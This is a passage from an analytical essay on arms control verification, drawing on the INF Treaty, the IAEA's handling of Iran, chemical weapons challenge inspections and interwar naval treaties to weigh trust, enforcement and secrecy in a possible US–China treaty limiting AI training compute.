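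The essay uses selected examples, however, and does not count how often rivals tried and failed to reach agreements. The INF Treaty is its only clear case of a deal struck in a tense period, so its argument depends heavily on whether 1987 really was tense. Vaynman's book draws on more cases, cataloguing about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Such agreements are only somewhat more common than wars between states. Distrust between states is far more common than either, so it cannot be enough to produce inspections. One reason, according to Vaynman, is that monitoring can expose a state's weaknesses as well as its compliance.

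### Had relations already changed by 1987?

The United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of friction in 1987. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February. That spring, the Senate urged Shultz not to travel to Moscow because of an espionage scandal over the Marine guards at the US embassy there, though the case turned out to rest on coerced false confessions. In April, Reagan described relations as "proceeding".

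Even so, talks had failed in 1983, when the two sides distrusted each other at least as much as in 1987 and the United States was already demanding verification. Better equipment does not explain the later success, since most of the inspectors' work needed little more than scales, tape measures and people who could read Russian. Bohlen and colleagues point instead to Gorbachev, who doubted that the Soviet economy could support such heavy military spending, and to NATO's resolve in deploying its missiles. Moscow concluded that it would rather give up its own missiles than live with the American ones. The agreement came partly from a change in relations and partly from pressure.

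By the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders also thought they needed less secrecy. Egel and Vaynman explain that earlier Soviet governments had feared that opening military sites would help the American armed forces and lead Soviet citizens to doubt the system's authority. Because the new leadership saw access as less dangerous, it needed less trust in American restraint before letting inspectors in.

The Soviet documents show much calculation and little trust. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, recommended offering a separate INF deal, mainly because of American domestic politics. The Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and Yakovlev thought only a major initiative would produce an agreement before the president left office. Jack Matlock, the US ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet acceptance of inspections came to symbolize new trust, which made the treaty possible.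 If Matlock was right, some of the trust came from the offer of access, before any inspector had arrived.

Vaynman's theory explains this mixture. A government that is 90% sure its rival wants to cheat will not sign. If upheaval in the rival's politics moves that estimate towards 50%, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive checks in case the rival does want to cheat. In 1987 the Americans were unsure what Gorbachev wanted, and the Soviets were watching Reagan's troubles at home. Vaynman concludes that these doubts probably enabled the treaty.

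The inspections then added to trust. Richter finds that the baseline visits largely confirmed the declared figures and improved each side's view of the other's intentions. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency told The Moscow Times (2012) that "growing trust" had let the two countries keep working together "through various international climates". The agency has reason to praise such work because it carries it out, but the thirteen years of visits are consistent with its claim.

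The INF Treaty therefore supports part of the view, because its inspections almost completely replaced trust in compliance. But they could not bring about the decision to let inspectors in, which came from a new Soviet leader, pressure from NATO's missiles and a changed attitude to secrecy. Many of the missiles were in other countries, so the United States also needed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany before Soviet inspectors could visit the sites there. A US–Chinese compute treaty would face the same difficulty wherever American or Chinese companies run data centres abroad.

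### A proposed AI treaty that assumes distrust

The fullest attempt to apply this reasoning to AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as central "due to the lack of trust between relevant parties".

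The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The agreement would limit the scale of training, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would ban runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Companies could keep using existing AI systems.

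To enforce these limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for visits.

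The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would fall below the 10²² threshold in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. Verification would therefore cover people as well as chips, and inspectors would interview researchers with the relevant skills, perhaps tens of thousands of them.

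The coalition would first use diplomacy, export controls, sanctions and visa bans against violators and states that do not join. If those failed, members could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence.

The MIRI agreement and the INF Treaty both assume that the other side may cheat, but their inspectors' tasks are less alike. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so once it took full effect, a single SS-20 would have been proof of a violation. The MIRI agreement allows chips to run existing AI systems but forbids large-scale training on the same chips. Inspectors would have to tell permitted use from forbidden use, much as INF inspectors had to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20, but physical measurements would not be enough. The INF inspectors at Votkinsk could also work from outside the factory gate, while MIRI's would be inside, next to hardware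 that holds some of the most valuable secrets in either country.

The agreement would therefore require much more trust in restraint, and its enforcement provisions could make that trust harder to get. The coalition's members would compile a register of every important data centre, and the same agreement would include the possibility of disrupting dangerous projects. A government that feared being accused one day could see the register as a list of targets.

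Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They expect it to come if leaders understand the danger, much as NATO's missiles and a failing economy changed Soviet calculations. In the meantime, they propose building up to the full agreement in stages. Although their plan assumes no trust in compliance, it begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, which get the two governments used to dealing with each other.

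## The view that inspections depend on enforcement

Inspectors can discover that a state is cheating, but they cannot make it stop. On the enforcement view, a state keeps to a treaty and admits inspectors because it fears what other governments will do if it does not. A regulator who believed this would spend less time on the rules for visits and more on finding out which governments would impose a penalty and whether they would still be willing to do so when the time came.

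### After detection

In *After Detection*, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) complained that the arms control debate put great stress on how to detect violations, when "detecting violations is not enough". Nearly four decades later, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Roberts called Iklé's title, "After detection—what?", the fundamental question about compliance.

Iklé had argued the year before, in the RAND Corporation study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may react politically. It may also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further.

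Restoring the situation that existed before a treaty is a weak deterrent, because a state that cheated ends up no worse off than if it had never signed, and it keeps any head start it gained before anyone noticed. If a state secretly trained a large AI system in breach of a compute treaty, and its rivals responded only by resuming their own training, the rivals would start months behind.

A government with something to hide can let inspectors in and be caught, or refuse and leave other states with only a suspicion. It will refuse unless the penalty for refusing is about as severe as the penalty for being caught. A treaty that punishes proven violations severely but treats refusals as administrative problems therefore gives cheats a reason to refuse.

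In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) studied four violators: Germany under the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet Union with its radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other states cared about stopping it. By 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing Versailles. The Soviet case comes closest to Iklé's argument, because Moscow built the radar even though it was likely to be detected. Soviet leaders assumed they could live with the American response. Washington demanded for more than six years that they dismantle the radar, and they eventually agreed, though Koch and colleagues accept that Gorbachev's arrival helped.

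All four cases involve violations, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, so the cases cannot show how often fear of a penalty leads states to comply. The study also comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that has produced several defences of Gray's paradox, and it cites the paradox with approval.

### Easy promises and hard ones

States generally keep their treaties, even though other states rarely punish violations. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers, argued in the early 1990s that punishment therefore has little to do with compliance. They thought that few violations are deliberate, and attributed the rest to ambiguous treaties, governments that lack the capacity to carry them out, and social or economic changes. They recommended managing these problems through consultation, technical and financial help, and greater transparency.

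Chayes and Chayes also thought sanctions did harm. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work mainly against weak states, so they look unfair. Retaliation for a minor breach can also set off a long series of retaliations. Chayes and Chayes also disagreed with Iklé about detection, arguing that a high chance of discovery lowers what a cheat can expect to gain and so deters violations "regardless of the prospect of sanctions". This is plausible when the gain depends on the violation staying secret for a long time.

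Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted that this made enforcement unnecessary. Compliance may be high only because most treaties require little. Governments choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect states to break. They compared the problem to that of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She hears about as few mistakes at their concerts as at those in a rival district that made no cuts, and she concludes that rehearsals do not make orchestras better. But the orchestras in her district may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

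Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model a treaty as a repeated game between two states. If one cheats, the other suspends cooperation for a number of periods. Cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ b(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where g is the extra gain from one period of cheating, b is what the treaty is worth to the cheat in each period compared with no treaty, n is the number of periods of punishment, and δ is the value of a benefit in the next period relative to the same benefit now.

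Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. The sum in brackets is then about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for permanent punishment. In their example, two states start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even permanent punishment cannot protect a treaty that cuts them by more than 37.19%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

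In this model, inspections can partly replace punishment. A period is the time a state can cheat before the other side notices and reacts, so faster detection shortens the period and makes g smaller. But the model assumes that the game continues as before once the punishment ends, which may be wrong for AI. If a secretly trained system gave its owner a lasting advantage, the other side might have nothing important left to withhold.

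The model shows what punishment deep treaties would need in theory, but it does not prove that real states comply because they fear punishment. It does explain how New START could require a lot of both sides with no penalty beyond withdrawal. In the model, the threat to withdraw is the punishment, and it works as long as each side values the limits on the other.

Chayes and Chayes were probably right about many everyday disputes. The dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, which experts settled in five days, was the kind of problem they had in mind. The Krasnoyarsk radar, however, was a deliberate violation. A compute regulator would have to deal with both kinds of problem, and they might look the same at first, since a company that has lost track of 500 chips and a government that is hiding them would both file a wrong register. It would make sense for the regulator to offer help first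 and demand access if the answers did not make sense. A state that was hiding chips would then have to weigh the consequences of refusing.

### From a finding to a penalty

When a treaty has only two parties, the injured state can decide for itself how to respond. Koch and colleagues think this helped at Krasnoyarsk. America's allies doubted that the violation was serious and would probably not have held out for six years. In a treaty with many parties, several bodies must cooperate to impose a penalty, and the IAEA's procedure is the best-developed example.

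The agency's inspectors report what they found and where they could not go. The 35-state Board of Governors then votes on whether the accused state has failed to comply. If the Board finds that it has, the agency's Statute requires the Board to report the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but only with at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. It has no banks or customs officers of its own, so governments have to freeze assets and stop cargoes themselves. A committee of the Council oversees the sanctions, and a panel of experts investigates whether anyone is breaking them.

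The inspectors' report is the only technical step. At every later step, a government may protect the accused state because that state is an ally or a customer, or because the government is in a dispute with the accuser.

Governments sometimes hide another state's violations instead of trying to enforce the rules. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, which draws on declassified American documents, finds that US leaders obscured nuclear violations when they thought the violator's progress was irreversible and would lead other states to break the rules too. Otherwise, they shared what they knew to reassure other states and organise punishment.

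### The votes on Iran

In June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations because it had not cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The same month, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. It later let inspectors back into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones.

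On 20 November 2025 the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to comply fully and to provide information about its enriched uranium. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that 19 states voted in favour, 3 voted against (China, Niger and Russia) and 12 abstained. Britain's ambassador told the Board that the resolution added nothing to Iran's existing obligations, but 16 of the 35 members did not support it. The abstentions did not stop the resolution, but they matter more for sanctions, which depend on governments choosing to enforce them at their own borders.

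Iran responded by formally ending the Cairo Agreement, a deal it had made with the agency that September on how to resume inspections of the bombed sites. The resolution may not have set inspections back much, since Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

The Statute required the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, but the Board waited more than a year. The four Western powers behind the resolutions described the delay as "patience and prudence" in a statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, and the same three states voted against.

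According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose the referral and can veto any penalty. When the Board first reported Iran, in 2006, the Council responded with a series of sanctions resolutions. The accused state and the procedure are the same now, but relations among the Council's permanent members are much worse, and one of them, the United States, has been at war with Iran since February 2026.

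### The disputed return of sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a way around the veto. The deal suspended UN sanctions, but a mechanism called "snapback" let a party restore them by notifying the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief (RFE/RL, 2025). A permanent member friendly to Iran therefore could not veto the return of the old sanctions, as it could a proposal for new ones.

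Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2025. The Security Council failed to continue the sanctions relief, and on 26 September it rejected, by nine votes to four, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Most Council members hold that the sanctions came back into force the next day.

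Russia and China disagree, arguing that the three European governments had no standing to trigger snapback and that all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the Council resolution behind the deal was due to expire. According to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, the two countries have acted on this view by keeping the sanctions committee from functioning. In April 2026 they rejected the candidates for its panel of experts, and the committee has no chair. In March the United States had to win a procedural vote, by 11 to 2, to hold a meeting about the committee's work.

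On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate. The panel had formally existed for a year but had no approved members, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). An American diplomat said the experts would have exposed illegal cooperation between Iran and its partners. Western governments may now set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as they did for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel on that country in 2024. Such a team can publish its findings, but governments that deny the sanctions exist are unlikely to act on them.

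By 19 November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). It has not given way despite two rounds of air strikes, an American blockade of its ports and American sanctions. Supporters of the enforcement view can blame the divisions among the enforcing states, but Iran was punished despite those divisions.

Schelling offers a better explanation, which is that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that compliance will end or prevent the harm. Iran's president has offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, and its foreign ministry blames the loss of access on the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Both positions serve Iran's interests, but they are also what one would expect from a government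 that doubts its attackers would hold back once inspections revealed where the uranium was.

### Why no state has demanded a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and its allies cannot easily block the inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it within 12 hours. No member has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997.

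Syria's case is strong evidence that the threat of a challenge inspection has not been enough to deter cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. In October 2017, investigators from the UN and the organisation that implements the convention concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin that April. Even then, no member demanded a challenge inspection.

Leklem and Maheshwari write that states do not demand challenge inspections when a great power is the violator's patron. They name no cases, but Syria fits this description. Russia protected it, vetoing the renewal of the investigators' mandate in November 2017.

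A patron matters even though it cannot block the inspection. Requesting one has immediate drawbacks for the accuser, which may have to reveal how it got its intelligence and may face a demand to open one of its own plants in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused looks innocent, and if the Executive Council decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs. Even if the inspectors find something, any serious penalty may need the approval of the Security Council, where the patron has a veto. Consistent with Iklé's argument, a state that expects no response to a violation has little reason to accept these drawbacks to expose it. Members can also ask each other for clarification, which causes less offence and probably explains some of the disuse of these inspections.

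### Inspections that no state has to demand

Leklem and Maheshwari propose that AI inspections start without one state having to accuse another. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with whatever data centres chose to share, and an anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection. No government would have to reveal its intelligence or confront the violator's patron. States might also find such a rule easier to accept when they sign the treaty, before they know whose data centres will trigger inspections.

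But someone has to decide what counts as an anomaly. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce one false alarm a day on average. Inspectors would have to choose which alarms to follow up, and that choice would make inspections political again. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but would let a careful cheat stay just below it. Much of the data would also come from the host state's own power companies, which the host could order to stop reporting, so the treaty would need to treat missing data as an anomaly too.

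The dispute over Iran suggests that governments would obstruct an automatic measure they opposed. Snapback was also automatic, and most governments accepted that it had restored the sanctions. But Russia and China denied that anyone had validly triggered it, and they prevented the committee and the panel from working. A government that did not want inspectors in a data centre could similarly dispute the readings and then refuse the inspectors visas.

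Automatic triggers do not settle who would punish a state that refuses an inspection. If the state imports its advanced chips, the countries that design and manufacture them could cut off the supply without a vote at the UN. This is probably the best penalty available to a compute regulator, though it would be less effective if the state had stockpiled chips or could buy them from a country outside the treaty. Other consequences need no organised decision. Blandford argues that states which break security commitments have historically faced hostile alliances, rivals that arm themselves and the loss of informal cooperation. These consequences develop slowly, however, and an AI developer may need only a few months.

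The United States and China could each veto any Security Council penalty against themselves, so each would have to enforce the treaty against the other. The most obvious way would be to threaten to end its own limits, as in the model of Downs and colleagues. But a government that joined because it thought unrestricted AI development could cause human extinction would be threatening to bring about the outcome it most feared, so its rival might not believe it. The remaining options are sanctions between the world's two largest economies or, as MIRI's draft agreement allows, action to disrupt dangerous projects, which could lead to war between two nuclear powers.

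## The view that inspections depend on what they expose

On this view, states refuse inspections mainly when access wide enough to prove compliance would also reveal secrets that weaken them. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off. Even a government that keeps every limit in a treaty may lose something by proving it. Inspectors who visit a missile base to count missiles also see how soldiers guard it, and inspectors in a data centre may learn how many chips the inspected state could use in a crisis. Before drafting any right of access, a regulator who held this view would ask what inspectors would see besides the chips.

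In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a general theory on the trade-off. They started from the cost of arming, which in 2016 was about $2.7 trillion worldwide, or 2.2% of everything the world produced. Rivals could in principle save this money by agreeing to whatever settlement an arms race would have led to. The usual explanation for why they seldom do is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman thought this explanation was incomplete, because it doesn't explain why states so often refuse inspections that could show they are not arming.

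### A minimum and a maximum of openness

The model has two states in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory or influence. One, the host, might arm. The other, the inspecting state, can attack, build up its own forces, tolerate the host's arming or offer a deal. A deal gives the host a better share of what is in dispute than it could otherwise expect, in return for not arming. Each attempt to arm costs the host money and may fail. If an attempt succeeds, everyone finds out and the host can demand more. If the inspecting state detects an attempt before then, it ends the deal.

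The host will comply only if the other side is likely enough to catch it cheating. In symbols, cheating does not pay as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is what the host expects to gain by cheating. The host succeeds with probability λ, values success G more than being caught and punished, and incurs a cost k by trying. The left-hand side is what the host expects to lose. S is the total value the two states save by having the deal, which is also the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance. The host loses that reward if it succeeds in arming, because success is visible, or if it fails and the other side notices, which happens with probability τ. δ discounts later benefits, as in the model of Downs and colleagues.

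The smallest τ that meets this condition is the minimum openness. It is higher when a state can arm quickly or when cheating would greatly change the balance of power. For example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much less to a rival that already has a hundred.

Openness also gives the inspecting state an advantage if it decides to attack or to start an arms race. A deal with inspections is safe for the host only if

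1 + δW(τ) + δH − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what the inspecting state could get by turning on the host after learning what openness τ reveals. H is what the host could expect after shutting the inspectors out and trying to arm. The right-hand side is the total value the two states have to divide, now and in future, with each period worth 1. The 1 on the left is the current period, which they have already divided. If these two payoffs add up to more than there is to share, no division can keep both states in the deal. W rises with τ, so the host can safely accept only so much openness.

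A deal with inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call an open deal, is possible only when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If the inspecting state can reach the minimum with its own satellites and spies, the two states can make a closed deal, which needs no inspectors and so avoids the trade-off. If it cannot, and the minimum exceeds the maximum, they make no deal.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a host that broke the deal would get only what it could have got by arming openly without one, so the inspecting state would lose nothing by signing. Trust in compliance would therefore be unnecessary. However, the inspecting state cannot commit itself not to exploit what it learns, which is the problem of trust in restraint.

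A refusal is also weak evidence of guilt in this model. Coe and Vaynman point out in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that, without a deal, the host stays closed to inspectors even when everybody knows it is arming, because it does not want to make an attack easier.

A technology that gave its first owner a decisive advantage would raise G, and with it the minimum openness. It would also raise H, so the host would need a larger share to stay in the deal, which would leave less for the inspecting state and lower the maximum. Governments that expected the first highly capable AI system to bring lasting dominance would therefore find a compute treaty especially hard to make.

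The severity of the trade-off depends on what the treaty limits and who is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without going anywhere else. Weapons work is small and quick, can pass for ordinary explosives testing, and could take place on many military bases. Inspections also reveal less new information about a country if it has a free press and private companies own the sites, because outsiders already know much of what an inspector would see.

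### Battleships without inspectors

Between the world wars, governments limited their large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and guns of these ships and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see it. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection of ship numbers and guns "clearly unnecessary". The French thought it difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think small excesses mattered.

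Aircraft and soldiers were harder to watch. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army in weeks from men who looked like civilians. Inspectors could have dealt with this. After the Treaty of Versailles, Allied inspectors in Germany had tried to distinguish civil from military aviation, and both Britain and France believed the system worked. France insisted on similar inspections in any wider agreement.

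Britain refused because it feared what inspectors would find, according to its internal papers. The Admiralty warned that they might discover that some of its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". Britain could accept the risk of low stocks only as long as other countries did not know about them. It had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little the promise was worth. The United States worried that visits "would lose us more by the information we might give out", and in particular that Japan would learn about the defences of the Philippines.

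British ministers were hiding weakness, partly from an ally. A government whose allies and rivals overestimated how advanced its AI programme was would have the same reason to keep inspectors out of its data centres, even if it was well below every limit in the treaty.

These papers are good evidence because they were not written to persuade foreigners. Coe and Vaynman found little support for a rival explanation, that governments tried to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. Governments did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

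The trade-off explains what the naval treaties covered better than it explains how long they lasted. Battleships were still easy to see in the 1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the limits.

The powers could also have avoided inspections by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military, because spies would have had little trouble noticing a tank. Coe and Vaynman note that this would have sacrificed the vehicles' value to the civilian economy. A compute treaty could similarly ban all very large data centres, and states could do much of the checking by satellite, but they would give up the medical and commercial uses along with the dangerous ones.

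### Three visits or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union understood the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate on disarmament, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also expose more American secrets. It expected that Soviet inspectors would learn a lot from seeing American atomic research, while American inspectors would gain more general information because Soviet society was so closed. The CIA recommended limits on inspection even though it saw no other way to ensure Soviet compliance.

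In the talks on a nuclear test ban, this problem led to a dispute over how many inspections to allow each year. Seismologists could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so American and British negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet negotiators accepted that visits could help but wanted them to be voluntary, and described compulsory ones as espionage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three visits a year and the United States was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind for which they had needed inspectors.

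This outcome fits the theory well, because the two sides narrowed the treaty to what each could check from outside. The numbers of visits fit it less well. If three a year were safe for the Soviet Union, it is hard to see how four more would have exposed anything seriously damaging. It is also not obvious that a ban with three visits would have been worthless to the United States. Daley argues that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

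The Soviet Union may have objected to inspections for reasons besides secrecy. A top secret paper written for the American arms control agency in 1963, cited by Coe and Vaynman, judged that Moscow mainly feared giving away military targets, but that Soviet leaders also had a fundamental objection to any authority on their territory that they did not control. They had accepted inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, so they did not reject all inspections on principle. However, Antarctica was not Soviet territory and held no Soviet military secrets, so the treaty does not help distinguish between the two motives.

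### From missiles to silos

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections to check. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials did not much want them either, because inspecting the parts of a missile that carry its warhead might reveal how American warheads got past defences. They concluded that inspecting factories would be against American interests and that a freeze without such inspections would be impossible to verify.

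Eight years later the same governments signed SALT I, the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which provided for no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. By then the United States was willing to rely on photographs from space. These reliably showed launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. In the model's terms, better outside observation had reached the minimum openness and made a closed deal possible.

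Satellites were probably not the whole reason. American spy satellites had been returning photographs since 1960, so the change was in how much officials thought they could learn from them. The Soviet Union was also well behind in numbers in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in the American lead. By 1972 it had caught up. Brazil objected to inspections in 1985 for a similar reason. The shift from missiles to launchers is stronger evidence for the theory, because Soviet parity does not explain why the negotiators chose to count silos.

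A compute regulator could make the same kind of choice. A treaty that limited the electrical capacity of data centres would be easier to check from outside than one that limited training runs, because satellites can photograph power lines but not chips. But the limit would be cruder, since newer chips do more computation with the same power.

### What a data centre would give away

Daley applies the trade-off to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain size and carry it out only under monitoring. To confirm a run's size, inspectors might ask how many chips the site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what the training involved. The answers would also help inspectors work out how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were, which sites did national security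 work, and how a leading company organised its most valuable process.

Daley places large computing sites somewhere between missile silos, which outsiders can find and recognise, and biotechnology, in which the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Private companies own many large data centres. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that inspections should be safer there than on military bases, as long as the companies' secrets have no military value. That may not be true of leading AI companies. If the balance of power came to depend on who had the best AI, a stolen training method could hurt a country more than a photograph of one of its airfields.

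AI may also make ordinary monitoring data more revealing. With good software, an analyst could use a year of power readings both to find an undeclared training run and to work out a laboratory's schedule. Future systems may extract much more from records that seem harmless now, so Daley expects the host to judge access by the worst case and offer less of it. The other side would then be less sure of compliance and ask for more access. Checks that reveal only whether a run was within the limit might break this cycle, though Daley considers them unproven against a hostile state.

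An international inspectorate might help too, if it told the other members only whether the host had complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would avoid the trade-off in principle. In practice, the inspecting state would have to trust the inspectorate to report any violation it found, and the host would have to believe that its rival had no spies among the inspectors.

### When a rival becomes hard to read

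In Coe and Vaynman's model, each state knows exactly how tempted the other is to cheat, though real governments have to guess. Vaynman's later work, *Enemies in Agreement*, is about what happens when governments lose confidence in their guesses.

Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty, in which rivals risked a deal with intensive monitoring once they became less sure that the other side would cheat. The theory also covers states that start with firm trust. A government that puts the chance of cheating at only 10% does not need inspectors, because an informal understanding takes less effort and reveals nothing. If it becomes less sure that the other side will comply, it hedges by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as reports and notifications. Intrusive inspections are therefore most likely between rivals whose firm distrust has recently turned into doubt.

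A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or a wave of riots can cause this doubt, even if foreign governments cannot tell how the country's policy will change.

Vaynman tested this on the catalogue of about 225 arms control agreements, which includes treaties between equals and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. For each agreement, the catalogue records how states were to learn about each other's compliance, from simple reports up to inspections. The statistical tests compare pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing. Without those pairs, the tests could not show what makes an agreement more likely. Vaynman measured domestic upheaval by counting changes of leader and cabinet, demonstrations, riots and strikes.

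One set of tests examined whether a pair of states signed an agreement, using logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Another set used related methods to examine how much monitoring the pair chose. In the original version of the study, a 2014 dissertation with data from 1816 to 2007, Vaynman found that both leadership change and public unrest made agreements more likely after controlling for other influences. Their effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relations, as the theory predicts.

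The tests show a pattern across many countries, but they measure upheaval, and researchers have to infer the doubt it supposedly causes. A new leader may make an agreement more likely simply by wanting one and being open about it. Leaders also change far more often than states sign arms control agreements, so upheaval can at most create an opportunity for one. Intrusive agreements are even rarer, so there are few cases from which to estimate when states accept inspectors.

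Vaynman's case studies include India and Pakistan, which signed the Lahore Declaration in February 1999 after a modest improvement in relations and changes of government in both countries. They agreed to notify each other of missile tests, a light measure that fits the idea of hedging. Within months they were fighting at Kargil. Vaynman also studies Egypt and Israel, which made peace in 1979, six years after their last war. The peace followed food riots in Egypt and the election of a new governing party in Israel. Their treaty relied on demilitarised zones and close monitoring, as one would expect of recent enemies taking a risk.

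Iran is a less clear case. Large protests followed its presidential election in 2009, but a proposal that year to swap some of its enriched uranium for reactor fuel failed. The nuclear deal of 2015 followed the election of a new president in 2013. The deal's monitoring was also uneven in a way that fits the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman note that it covered reactors and centrifuge plants thoroughly but did not give inspectors easy access to military bases, where they could have identified targets for an attack.

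Vaynman's two arguments are compatible when inspections have to stay imperfect. They seem to conflict because, in the model with Coe, a state can make a deal with a rival it fully expects to cheat if given the chance. But if a host can safely allow only moderate openness, inspectors may miss some cheating. A government that is only half sure of its rival's bad faith may accept that risk, while one that is certain will not.

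This suggests that a compute regulator should prepare the technical details of inspections before anyone wants inspections. A change of leader in Washington or Beijing might create an opportunity that lasts a year or two, and negotiators could miss it if they first had to work out how to count chips.

### Trust and enforcement in one example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the fear of exposure and the threat of punishment work together.

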